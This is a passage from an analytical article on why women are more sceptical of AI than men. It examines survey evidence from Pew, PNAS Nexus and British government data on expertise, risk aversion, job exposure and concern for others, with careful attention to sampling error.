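These refusals matter less for the gap between boys and girls. If the missing boys and girls were both 10 points less optimistic than those who took part, the gap would stay the same. Among all eligible teenagers, the true gap in optimism about AI's effect on them personally would be zero only if the missing girls were about 26 points more likely than the missing boys to expect a positive effect, which is hard to believe.

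Many more households dropped out at earlier stages, and the cumulative response rate was 1.2%. As in Pew's surveys of adults, weighting cannot fully correct for having too few families who dislike technology.

The sample is also too small to show reliably how the gap differs between groups of teenagers. With 764 boys and 673 girls, the margin of error on the overall gap is about 6 points. For a subgroup a quarter of that size, it would be about 12 points, larger than either gap in the table.

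### Adults under 30

Opinions may also change as teenagers grow up. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) shows that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group in February 2026:

| Expect a negative effect | Ages 13–17 | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On them personally | 15% | 37% | 30% | 28% |
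| On society | 26% | 48% | 39% | 37% |

The 22-point difference between teenagers and adults under 30 is surprisingly large for groups so close in age. Some of it may come from differences between the surveys, since Pew questioned the teenagers four to five months earlier, through a different panel and only with their parents' permission. But young adults also have more immediate reasons to worry, because many are looking for work or have just started working. In June 2026, McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, up from 61% in 2024.

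Young adults have also quickly become more wary of AI. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in June 2026. Among people aged 14 to 29, Gallup found that the share who were excited about AI fell by 14 points in a year, to 22%. The teenagers Pew surveyed in 2025 may therefore become less optimistic too, and if girls and boys do so at different rates, the gap between them will change.

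On these questions, Pew has published comparisons of men with women and of younger with older adults, but not of young men with young women, so its results do not show whether the gender gap is larger or smaller among adults under 30 than among older adults. The closest substitute is Gallup's result on learning, because 877 of its 1,572 respondents were adults aged 18 to 29. It suggests that women in this generation worry more than men about at least one effect of AI, although the difference could come mostly from the teenagers in the sample.

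## What women and men who are AI experts think

Women who work on AI are more optimistic about it than other women, but much less optimistic than the men in their field. In its 2024 survey of American AI experts, Pew Research Center found that 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The survey can test the idea that women in the general public doubt AI because they know less about it. If that were the main reason, men and women who know a lot about AI should have similar opinions.

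### Who the experts were

Pew Research Center counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, did work or research related to AI, and had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences included large research meetings such as NeurIPS, business events such as the AI Summit New York, and meetings on ethics and fairness. Pew found e-mail addresses for 7,933 people and offered most of them a $25 gift card to take part. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12%.

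Women made up 21% of the respondents (about 213 people) and men 74%. In *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, Brian Kennedy of Pew Research Center explains that the team expected to find few women, so it included groups that meet alongside NeurIPS, such as Women in Machine Learning, and made the sample large enough to compare men with women.

About four in five of the experts were under 45, two-thirds worked at a college or university, and 40% were still students. Almost all had heard a lot about chatbots (97%) and had used one (98%), so the men and women hardly differed in basic familiarity with AI.

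There are no reliable figures on who works in AI, so Pew could not weight the answers to match the whole field. The results describe only the experts who responded.

### How their answers compare with the public's

Pew asked the public the same questions in August 2024:

| Answer | Men | Women | Percentage-point gap | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US: experts | 63% | 36% | 27 | 3.0 |
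| AI will have a positive effect on the US: public | 22% | 12% | 10 | 2.1 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them: experts | 81% | 64% | 17 | 2.4 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them: public | 31% | 18% | 13 | 2.0 |
| More excited than concerned: experts | 53% | 30% | 23 | 2.6 |
| More excited than concerned: public | 15% | 7% | 8 | 2.3 |
| Will one day trust AI with important decisions: experts | 58% | 30% | 28 | 3.2 |
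| Will one day trust AI with important decisions: public | 18% | 9% | 9 | 2.2 |

If the experts were a random sample, the margin of error on each gap between men and women would be about 7 points. All four gaps are much larger than that.

In percentage points, three of the four gender gaps are clearly wider among experts than among the public. The exception is personal benefit, where the difference between 17 and 13 points could be due to chance. But few members of the public gave positive answers, which left little room for a large gap. If experts had the same odds ratio as the public for AI's effect on the country, 45% of female experts would have been optimistic, and the gap would still have been 18 points. The odds ratios for excitement and personal benefit are too similar in the two groups to show a real difference. The odds ratios for trust and the effect on the country are higher among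 experts, but chance could produce differences of about that size.

Women and men differ more clearly in their pessimism about AI. Among experts, 23% of women and 12% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, so women's odds were 2.2 times men's. Among the public, 37% of women and 32% of men expected a negative effect, and women's odds were only 1.2 times men's. The pattern was the same for expecting personal harm and for being more concerned than excited. Female experts were still less pessimistic than men in the general public on all three questions.

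Uncertainty explains little of the gap among experts. Only 5% of female experts and 6% of male experts were unsure how AI would affect the country, compared with 19% of women and 12% of men in the general public. The share who expected a negative effect was 11 percentage points higher among female experts than male experts, and 36% of the women expected equal good and bad, compared with 19% of the men.

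### Where male and female experts disagree most

Male experts were also more optimistic than female experts about particular areas of life:

| Expect AI to have a positive effect on | Male experts | Female experts | Percentage-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School education | 68% | 42% | 26 |
| The environment | 43% | 18% | 25 |
| The economy | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| Medical care | 89% | 72% | 17 |

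Pew asked only about half of the experts each of these questions, so the margins of error are about 9 or 10 points. Nearly three-quarters of female experts expected AI to improve medical care, compared with 54% of men and 34% of women among the public.

Female experts surveyed by Pew Research Center were more worried than male experts about the misuse of personal data, bias in AI's decisions and inaccurate information, the specific problems on which the two groups differed most. Women were also somewhat more worried about AI weakening connections between people (45% against 35%), but men and women were similarly worried about job losses and impersonation. More of the women wanted greater control over how AI is used in their own lives (67% against 54%).

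Men and women in the field also disagreed about whether the people who design AI consider women's experiences and views:

| Say designers take a group's views into account at least somewhat well | Men's views | Women's views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male experts | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| Female experts | 86% | 27% | 59 |
| Men in the general public | 43% | 33% | 10 |
| Women in the general public | 40% | 22% | 18 |

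Female and male experts, and women and men in the general public, all thought AI designers took more account of men's views than of women's, but female experts saw by far the largest difference. Only 9% of female experts were unsure how well designers consider women's views, compared with 18% of male experts and, among the general public, 39% of women and 36% of men. Many of the experts design AI or work alongside people who do, so they have better grounds for an opinion than most people. But their answers are still opinions, and male and female experts in the same field disagree about the size of the difference.

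### What the test shows about knowledge

Women are less optimistic about AI than men even among people who work on it, so a lack of expertise cannot be the only reason for the gap. It may still be one of the reasons among the general public.

Experts of both sexes were much more optimistic than the public. Among female experts, 36% expected AI to be good for the country, three times the share of other women and more than the 22% of men in the general public. Learning about AI may make people more optimistic, but people who already like AI are also more likely to make a career of it, and a one-time survey cannot separate these effects. If learning raised men's and women's optimism equally, it would not close the gap between them.

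University students in Britain show a similar pattern, although most of them are not AI experts. In *More fear than hope*, Simperl (2026) reports that about 60% of male students and 40% of female students thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 30% of men and 18% of women in the general public. The percentage-point gap was wider among students (about 20 against 12), but men's odds of a positive view were about twice women's in both groups. More education doesn't seem to remove the gap either.

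### Other surveys of AI researchers

A larger survey also found that female researchers worry more about bias. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, 18% of them women, working in 92 countries. The team, from University College London, ran the survey in June and July 2024, just before Pew's, by e-mailing a random selection of people who had recently written AI papers.

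The researchers described their biggest worry about AI in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into 51 categories. Bias was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men. With so many categories, two or three might differ between men and women by chance, but this difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Almost all the researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people, and women agreed more strongly.

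These results fit Pew's finding on bias, but they are weaker evidence about optimism. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. They report these figures for all researchers together, so the figures don't show whether women were less optimistic than men. A researcher can also name bias as her main worry and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

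### Field, employer and age

Some of the gap between men and women in Pew's survey may come from field rather than gender. The conferences covered both building AI and studying its effects on society. Women may be more common in the second kind of research, and people who study AI's harms may be less optimistic about it. Pew's published results compare experts by gender, age and employer, but not by field.

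Experts' fields would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole gap in optimism between men and women. If 65% of technical experts and 25% of experts on ethics and society were optimistic about AI's effect on the country, regardless of sex, about 5% of the men and 73% of the women would have to work on ethics and society to match the actual rates of 63% for men and 36% for women. If the shares were instead 10% of men and 30% of women, field would explain 8 of the 27 percentage points.

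Women seem to be somewhat more common in research on AI's risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, 26% of those who gave their gender were women, compared with 21% in Pew's survey and 18% in O'Donovan's. If a fifth of Pew's experts worked on risk and women were 26% of that group, about 25% of the women and 19% of the men would be risk specialists. With the same rates of optimism as before, this difference would explain only about 2 points of the gap. Women may be much more common at conferences on AI ethics, though, in which case field would explain more of the gap.

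Differences in field also make expertise harder to compare. Pew counted both a speaker on AI policy and an engineer who trains models as experts, and did not test their knowledge, although the engineer probably knows more about how the models work. If more of the women came from less technical fields, the men may still have known more about the technology on average. But someone who doubts AI may choose to study its harms for that reason, and comparing only men and women in the same field would then hide part of a real difference in opinion.

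Employer and age matter less. Pew Research Center found that 63% of experts at private companies and 55% of those at colleges and universities were optimistic about AI's effect on the country. Even if every man worked for a company and every woman for a university, this 8-point difference would account for less than a third of the gender gap. Optimism hardly varied by age, at 57% among experts under 30 and 54% among those aged 45 or over. But age is only a rough guide to seniority, and Pew did not report results by rank.

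### Who chose to answer

The survey had a response rate of 12%, so the experts who answered may differ from those who did not. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to another survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculates that such surveys attract junior researchers, who get less e-mail, and people keen to be heard.

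As in Pew's survey of teenagers, non-response could account for the whole gap only if it affected the sexes very differently. If 63% of all experts of each sex were optimistic about AI's effect on the country, and the men who answered were typical, then women who were not optimistic would have to be three times as likely to answer as women who were. That is unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could have made the gap look several points wider or narrower than it is. For example, if women who were not optimistic were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true share of optimistic women would be about 46%, and the gap would be 17 points rather than 27.

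## Explanation: risk aversion and exposure to job loss

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why women are more doubtful about AI than men. Women may be more averse to risk, and so less willing to accept AI's dangers in return for uncertain benefits. They may also have more to lose, if AI threatens more of their jobs than men's. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues tested both ideas with a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (PNAS Nexus, January 2026).

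In an earlier survey of ten advanced economies, most of the team had found that women were more sceptical than men of automation and AI. Magistro told Caltech that this work had not fully explained why.

### How the study measured opinion and risk

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,049 people from its opt-in panel in November 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the potential risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*.

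Women's average was therefore 11% higher. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes women as "about 11% more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but a difference between average scores does not show how many people hold a view. Both averages were slightly below the midpoint of 5, so neither sex leaned towards thinking the risks were greater.

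The gap of 0.49 points is small, about a twentieth of the scale. If scores had a standard deviation of 3, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time. The margin of error on the gap would be about 0.2 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. Borwein and her co-authors compare the gap with the one in attitudes to foreign trade, which women have long been more likely than men to want to restrict.

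To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked people to choose between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of winning $2,000. The gamble has the same average payoff as the certain option:

0.5 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $1,000

Someone who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. A risk-averse person takes the certain $1,000, because a second $1,000 would add less to their well-being than the first. Suppose the value of money to someone is its square root. The certain $1,000 is then worth 31.6 units, and the gamble is worth half the square root of 2,000, or 22.4. This person would give up the gamble for any certain payment above $500, since the square root of 500 is also 22.4. Similarly, someone might think AI equally likely to improve or worsen their working life and still not want to take the chance.

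Women chose the certain $1,000 more often than men, whatever their education. But a single choice sorts people into only two groups. Someone who would gamble for $2,100 and someone who would not gamble for $10,000 both take the $1,000, and the study treats them as equally risk-averse.

Exposure to job loss was harder to measure. Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, reports that the team used education and occupational field as proxies. The researchers reasoned that people with more education could adapt more easily to technological change, and they checked the results with scores for each job's exposure to automation and AI. Education is a better measure of how well people might cope with disruption than of how likely they are to face it, since some of the occupations most exposed to AI usually require a degree.

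### How much of the gap each factor explains

Risk aversion mattered more for women's opinions than for men's, so the results do not give each factor a fixed share of the gap. Men and women who chose the gamble rated AI about equally risky, and a clear gap appeared only among those who took the certain $1,000.

The invented figures below fit this pattern and the study's overall averages:

| | Men | Women |
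|---|---|---|
| Share who choose the gamble | 40% | 25% |
| Their average score for AI's risk | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Share who choose the certain $1,000 | 60% | 75% |
| Their average score for AI's risk | 4.63 | 5.16 |
| Average score for everyone | 4.38 | 4.87 |

If 40% of women had chosen the gamble, the same share as men, women's average in this example would be 4.70 and the gap would be 0.32 points instead of 0.49. So about a third of the gap would come from the larger share of women who are risk-averse. The rest would come from the difference between risk-averse women and risk-averse men, which the lottery question alone does not explain. Risk-averse women may be more risk-averse than the men in the same group, or they may have other reasons to worry about AI.

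The equal scores of women and men who chose the gamble are also less certain than the overall gap. In the example, about 380 women and 610 men would have chosen it, and the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be nearly 0.4 points, so a modest gap could exist in this group too.

Exposure to job loss seems to explain less of the gap than risk aversion. People with university degrees thought AI less risky than people without them, but ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women rated AI as riskier than men did at each level of education. Differences in education could not have produced the overall gap, because women are overtaking men in post-secondary education, which should make them less worried on average if education protects people from AI.

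The job scores fit the explanation better, because they showed women to be more exposed than men. But if fear for their own jobs were the main cause of women's doubts, women in safe jobs should be much less doubtful than women in threatened ones. Fortune (2026) reported that women saw AI as riskier than men did, both in jobs that AI could complement and in jobs that it could automate. The Brighter Side also reported that, among risk-averse people, men's opinions depended somewhat more on their own exposure than women's did.

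### What the experiment shows

The same study included a preregistered experiment. Participants read about a company that was considering generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability that adopting it would create more jobs at the company than it destroyed. Participants then rated their support for adoption on a five-point scale.

Women supported adoption almost as strongly as men when net job gains were certain. When the probability of net gains was 30%, support averaged 2.63 among women and 2.98 among men. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, this 0.35-point gap is 9% of its length, compared with 5% for the gap in the general question about risks and benefits.

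This is the strongest causal evidence in the study. The experiment assigned the odds at random, so the people who saw good odds were similar, on average, to those who saw bad odds, and the worse odds must have caused the fall in support. Borwein and colleagues found that the fall was steeper among women. But no experiment can assign people their sex or their lifelong attitude to risk, so this one does not show why women reacted more strongly. The lottery result is only a correlation. People with few savings, for example, have good reason both to take the certain $1,000 and to fear changes at work.

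Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment does not establish this, because lowering the probability of job gains makes the outcome worse on average as well as less certain. Women's support could fall faster because they dislike uncertainty more than men do, or because they object more to job losses, including other people's.

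Asking about a company that was certain to cut jobs would help to separate these explanations. The gap should disappear again if women mainly dislike uncertainty, but be at its widest if they object more to job losses than men do. Comparing a 50% chance of net gains with a 30% chance would also help. Uncertainty, as measured by variance, peaks at 50%, so a wider gap at 30% would suggest that women were reacting to the worse outlook.

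Participants' views on regulation fit both explanations. ScienceBlog reports that women's support for government intervention rose as job losses became more likely, while men's barely changed.

### What people wrote about benefits and risks

The researchers also asked people to describe the benefits and risks of AI in their own words. They analysed the answers with structural topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts words that often occur together into topics and estimates how common each topic is among groups such as men and women.

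Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to write that they did not know what AI's benefits were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure of any benefits or to write that there were none. Men more often mentioned efficiency, productivity and advances in medicine and science. Both sexes named job loss, the loss of skills and financial inequality among the main risks.

Women were also unsure more often than men in Pew's surveys, even before chatbots became popular. Pew Research Center (2022) reported that 34% of women and 26% of men could not say whether it was good for society that social media companies used algorithms to find false information. For police use of face recognition, the figures were 31% and 22%.

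Risk aversion explains this part of the gap less well. A risk-averse person sees a possible benefit and decides it isn't worth the risk, but many of these women did not name any benefit. They may have had less experience of AI's benefits, or been more willing than men to admit that they didn't know.

### Earlier research on gender and technological risk

Long before generative AI, researchers had found that women saw more danger than men in many technologies. In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of about 1,500 Americans who had rated the risk from 25 health and environmental hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men gave lower ratings than white women and people of other races did. The gap between men and women was much smaller among people of other races.

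About 30% of the white men accounted for most of this difference, which researchers call the "white male effect". These men saw very little risk in most of the hazards, and on average they had more education, higher incomes and more conservative views than other people. Flynn and his co-authors suggested that white men might see less risk because they had more control over technology and benefited more from it. If women were more worried simply because they were more averse to risk in general, the gap should have been similar in every racial group.

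A minority of men could also account for the gap in opinions about AI. If a quarter of men rated AI two points less risky than women did, and the other men agreed with women, men's average risk rating would be about half a point lower than women's, as it was in the PNAS Nexus study. Researchers would then need to explain the confidence of some men more than the caution of women.

So far, there is little evidence that the white male effect applies to AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, found that gender consistently predicted people's views of AI, while being white predicted none of the outcomes. This doesn't quite test the effect, because if white men were unusually confident and white women unusually worried, the two could cancel out and race would appear not to matter.

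Politics does not clearly fit the older pattern either. The least worried men in the 1994 survey were unusually conservative, but *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that conservatives saw more risk than liberals in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. Men saw less risk than women in both, and in AI generally. Political views of AI may have changed since that paper, as conservatives were much more positive than liberals in Morgan Stanley's poll of September 2026.

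### Whether women are generally more risk-averse

Economists disagree about how much women's choices reflect a general aversion to risk. Rachel Croson and Uri Gneezy reviewed the experimental evidence in 2009 and concluded that women were more risk-averse than men in most tasks. In 2016, Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto argued that the result depended on the task. They pooled data on about 7,000 people from 54 studies that used the same test, in which every choice is between two gambles, and found a negligible difference between men and women. Larger differences tended to appear in tests that offered a safe option.

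Women are most likely to appear more cautious than men in tests that offer a guaranteed payoff, as the question in the PNAS Nexus study does with its guaranteed $1,000. They may value certainty more than men do without being more averse to risk in general. That would fit the experiment, in which the gap disappeared when job gains were certain.

Attitudes to risk are also linked to opinions of AI when the question about risk has no safe option. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with 0.2 points more support for developing AI further, on the study's scale of agreement. If women rated themselves one point less willing than men, this relationship would predict 0.2 points less support for AI among women.

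Risk aversion does not necessarily stop people from using a technology. *Risk, gender, and digital finance*, a study of 1,126 people in China, found that women were more risk-averse than men but at least as likely to make financial transactions digitally. The researchers attribute this partly to the expectation that women manage household money, which gives them practical reasons to use the services.

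### Whether women's jobs are more exposed

Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's on some measures but not on others. The gap is widest in the jobs that AI seems most able to automate. In high-income countries, these jobs make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to an estimate by the United Nations' International Labour Organization and NASK, a Polish research institute, reported in Fortune (2025). Clerical and administrative work is the most exposed.

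The difference is smaller when researchers also count jobs in which AI could assist people without replacing them. In Pew Research Center's *Exposure of workers to AI*, 19% of American workers were in the most exposed jobs in 2022, including 17% of men, which implies about 21% of women. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers men's and women's overall exposure roughly equal. It finds that the most exposed occupations, such as those in science, engineering and information technology, are often mostly male and usually require a degree.

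Exposure also depends on the kind of AI. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found that mostly female occupations were more exposed to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while mostly male ones were more exposed to AI more broadly. In mostly male occupations, exposure was concentrated in skilled and well-paid work, whereas in mostly female ones it was about as high in badly paid work as in well-paid work.

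Losing a job also does more harm to people who can't easily find another. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, estimated that about 6 million American workers would find it hardest to adapt if they lost their jobs to AI. According to CBS News, 86% of them are women. Brookings also found that about 70% of workers in exposed jobs could probably move to new ones, so high exposure alone does not make a worker vulnerable.

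Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, argue that exposure scores leave out much of what could make AI worse for women. They describe four kinds of disadvantage:

- Women have less time to learn to use AI because they do more unpaid care.
- At work, other people may judge women who use AI to be less competent, while women who avoid it may fall behind.
- Women are concentrated in certain occupations, and employers undervalue the work they do there.
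- Women are also more likely to have the insecure jobs that Seo and Chung call "outsider jobs".

This framework is theoretical and does not measure job losses, but it explains how a man and a woman whose tasks are equally exposed to AI could reasonably expect it to affect them differently.

### Employment since 2022

Employment figures give women without degrees some reason to worry. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), an analysis for Pew Research Center, compares American employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. It estimates that in occupations with an AI exposure score of 0, men's employment fell by 4.9% and women's by 0.1%. In occupations with a score of 3.5, men's employment grew by 17.8% and women's by 0.5%.

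Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, reports how the results differed by education. The table shows how employment growth changed with each extra point of exposure, across 480 occupations:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

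The figures for people with a bachelor's degree are not statistically significant. For women with no more than a high school education, the estimates imply that employment did about 18% worse in an occupation that scored two points higher than another (0.905² ≈ 0.82). For men with the same education, it did about 18% better. Few of these men benefited, though, because most men without degrees work in jobs with low exposure, such as truck driving and construction. Women without degrees more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives.

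Adkins notes that AI may not have caused these differences. The comparison starts before the pandemic, which also changed employment, and 2023 was too early for most employers to have replaced many workers with chatbots. Muro, of Brookings, told CBS News that the clerical occupations most at risk had been "under attack for a long time". Employers may also have replaced retiring secretaries who had no degree with younger women who have one. That would count as a loss for less educated women even if the number of secretaries stayed the same.

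The figures also don't show that exposed occupations are shrinking. Combined employment of men and women grew by 9.3% in occupations with a score of 3.5 and fell by about 2.6% in those with a score of 0. Smith thinks it is too early to tell whether AI will create or destroy jobs in the long run.

The evidence of harm to young workers is clearer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Adjusted for changes that affected whole firms, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting workers. Experienced workers' employment remained stable.

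An update in July 2026 broke down the payroll results by gender for the first time. Fortune (2026) reports that employment grew more slowly among women aged 22 to 25 than among men of the same age, partly because more of the women worked in exposed occupations. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers had widened by about half a percentage point a month since the original paper.

Young graduates of both sexes have also suffered. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Many young men are at risk too, since software development is highly exposed and mostly male.

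Women are also less likely to get the new jobs that AI creates. LinkedIn found that they made up 26% of Americans hired into AI occupations in 2025, according to Adkins.

The job losses cannot have created the gap in opinion, though, because women were already more concerned than men about AI in 2021. Pew found a decline only among women without degrees, yet female graduates and female AI experts are also more doubtful about AI than their male counterparts. Fear of *future* losses could affect all these women, but it would explain the gap only if women expect such losses more than men do or worry more about them.

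### Whether women worry more about jobs

The evidence for this explanation is mixed, but women are less hopeful than men about AI's effect on the economy. In a survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 36% of men and 18% of women thought AI would improve the state's economy. An earlier version of the PNAS Nexus paper, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, also describes women as more likely than men to emphasise economic risks such as job displacement.

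When surveys ask about job losses directly, men and women differ less. In Pew's 2024 survey, men and women were about equally worried about AI taking jobs, among both the public and experts. In the British data that Stephany and Duszynski analysed, women were 54% of the people who named job displacement as a risk of AI. If half of all respondents were women, then women were only about 17% more likely than men to name it.

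*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) found that men were slightly more anxious about jobs than women. In its survey of 1,151 adults between July and October 2024, men averaged 2.95 and women 2.83 on a five-point scale of anxiety about AI replacing jobs. If men and women were equally anxious, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.039).

But the researchers compared men and women on nine scales. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is about 37%:

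1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

They therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which ranks results from the smallest p-value to the largest and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. The result on jobs ranked fourth, so its p-value had to be below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, and it was not. The study does not show that men worry more about their jobs, but it also does not support the idea that women do.

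Three small differences remained after the correction. Men were more anxious about interacting with AI. Women were more suspicious that others were using AI for surveillance and control, and more eager to learn about AI. Men and women did not differ significantly in general anxiety about AI when compared directly, but women were slightly more anxious after Uğur and Dursun controlled for age, marital status, employment and AI use. Another study, *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, found greater AI anxiety among women.

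Uğur and Dursun found no significant differences between age groups on any of the nine scales after the correction, whereas Pew found young American adults more pessimistic than older ones. They recruited people through mailing lists, social media, schools and community settings rather than at random, so their results may not apply to any country's population. People who used AI were more anxious about it than people who did not, which suggests that wider use does not necessarily reduce worry.

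Risk aversion could explain the gender gap even if men and women worry equally about job losses. A man and a woman may think AI equally likely to put people out of work, but the woman may want a larger or more certain benefit before she thinks the risk is worth taking.

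## Explanation: concern about harm to others and to women

Women may doubt AI because of what it does to other people, or to women in particular, as well as because of risks to themselves, such as losing a job. Stephany and Duszynski argue that concern about harm to society partly explains why fewer women than men use AI regularly. They think hesitation may be a reasonable response to unsolved problems such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. If so, closing the gap will require developers and governments to make AI safer, as well as teaching women to use it.

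Earlier research gives the idea some support. Stephany and Duszynski cite studies in which women expressed more compassion for others and more support for equality than men did. In studies of students, women were more likely than men to think that using AI for coursework was unethical or made cheating easier. In Pew's 2024 survey, American women were more concerned than men about the loss of human connection, by a wider margin than for any other problem.

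### How the study measured use and concern

The data come from a British government survey that questioned 4,225 adults online in 2023 and 4,947 different adults in 2024. Stephany and Duszynski report that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. They describe these as figures for the full sample, but the figures must refer mainly to 2024, because the 2023 rates are only 14.3% and 9.7%. The paper's appendix gives slightly different rates for 2024, 20.4% and 14.7%, a gap of 5.7 percentage points.

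The gap between men and women of the same age was larger than the overall gap, averaging about 8 points across the seven age groups. Women made up 70% of the respondents aged 18 to 24, who use AI more than average, and this raised women's overall rate.

The two researchers measured concern with an index that averages four yes-or-no items, which record whether a person named mental health, the environment, data privacy or jobs as an area that AI puts at risk. A person who named only privacy and jobs scores 0.5.

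This index measures which risks people prioritise rather than how worried they are. According to the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, respondents to the 2023 survey could choose up to three of the "greatest risks" from a list, so nobody could score more than 0.75. Someone who worried about everything but chose terrorism, disinformation and the loss of human control would score zero.

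The index also does not separate concern for others from concern for oneself. In 2024, 38% of respondents chose job losses, 24% data privacy, 10% mental health and 9% the environment. Jobs and privacy therefore account for about three-quarters of the choices that the index counts, and people may choose them because they fear for their own jobs or data.

The appendix figures imply that women score no higher than men on the index, with both averaging about 0.20. Women were slightly more likely than men to choose jobs (39% against 36%) and mental health (11% against 9%), while men were slightly more likely to choose privacy (26% against 23%) and the environment (9% against 8%).

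Yet women in the same survey had clearly more negative opinions of AI. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that women's odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on society were 40% lower than men's, after allowing for age, region and other characteristics. The index does not capture the cause of that difference. The index can help to explain the gap in use only if women react more strongly than men to the same concerns.

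### Use among people with the same concern

Stephany and Duszynski found that the gap in weekly use was wider among people who named certain risks:

| Risk named in 2024 | Women who use AI weekly | Men who use AI weekly | Percentage-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 |
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| Environment | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
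| Job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| Bias | 15.8% | 22.2% | 6.4 |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 3.6 |

The paper's most striking result is the gender gap in AI use among people worried about mental health, which is 16.8 points in the main text and 19.5 in the appendix. The gap is wide because men who worried about mental health used AI far more often than men in general, while women who worried about it used AI about as often as women in general. If concern mainly kept women away from AI, the worried women should have used it less than other women.

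Age could hide some of the effect, because younger people are more likely both to name mental health and to use AI. In 2023, 16% of people aged 18 to 34 named mental health, compared with 10% of those aged 55 and over. But differences of this size would raise the expected rate of AI use among worried women by only a point or two, which is less than the 4-point margin of error for this group of about 280 women.

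Concern about data privacy fits the argument better. About 11.8% of women who named it as a concern used AI weekly, compared with about 15.6% of other women, a difference slightly larger than its 3-point margin of error. Men who named it used AI about as much as other men. Both women and men who named the environment used AI more than those who did not, perhaps because younger people share that concern.

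The index consists of the four risks, out of 11 in the appendix, with the widest gaps between men and women. Stephany and Duszynski say they wanted to capture concern about society. The index leaves out disinformation and unaccountable AI, which are also concerns about society, and the gaps among people who named those were narrower than average. If the results influenced the choice of items, the index will seem more closely related to the gender gap than one chosen in advance would.

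Some of the groups are also very small. The widest gap in the paper, 45.7 points, is among people who both worried about mental health and had high AI literacy. If high literacy means being able to explain AI in detail, as 15% of respondents said they could, this group probably contained fewer than 100 people, and the margin of error would be close to 20 points. The researchers also compared many pairs of characteristics, so the widest gap is probably partly due to chance. Among people who worried about both mental health and jobs, the gap was only 6 points, although both concerns are supposed to widen it.

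### What the prediction models show

Stephany and Duszynski next tested how well concern predicts who uses AI. They used random forests, a method that builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their predictions. A tree might first divide people by digital literacy and then divide each group by education. They built separate models for women and men in three age groups to predict weekly personal use from digital literacy, education, occupation and the index of concern.

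The method gives each variable an importance score, which measures how much it contributes to the predictions:

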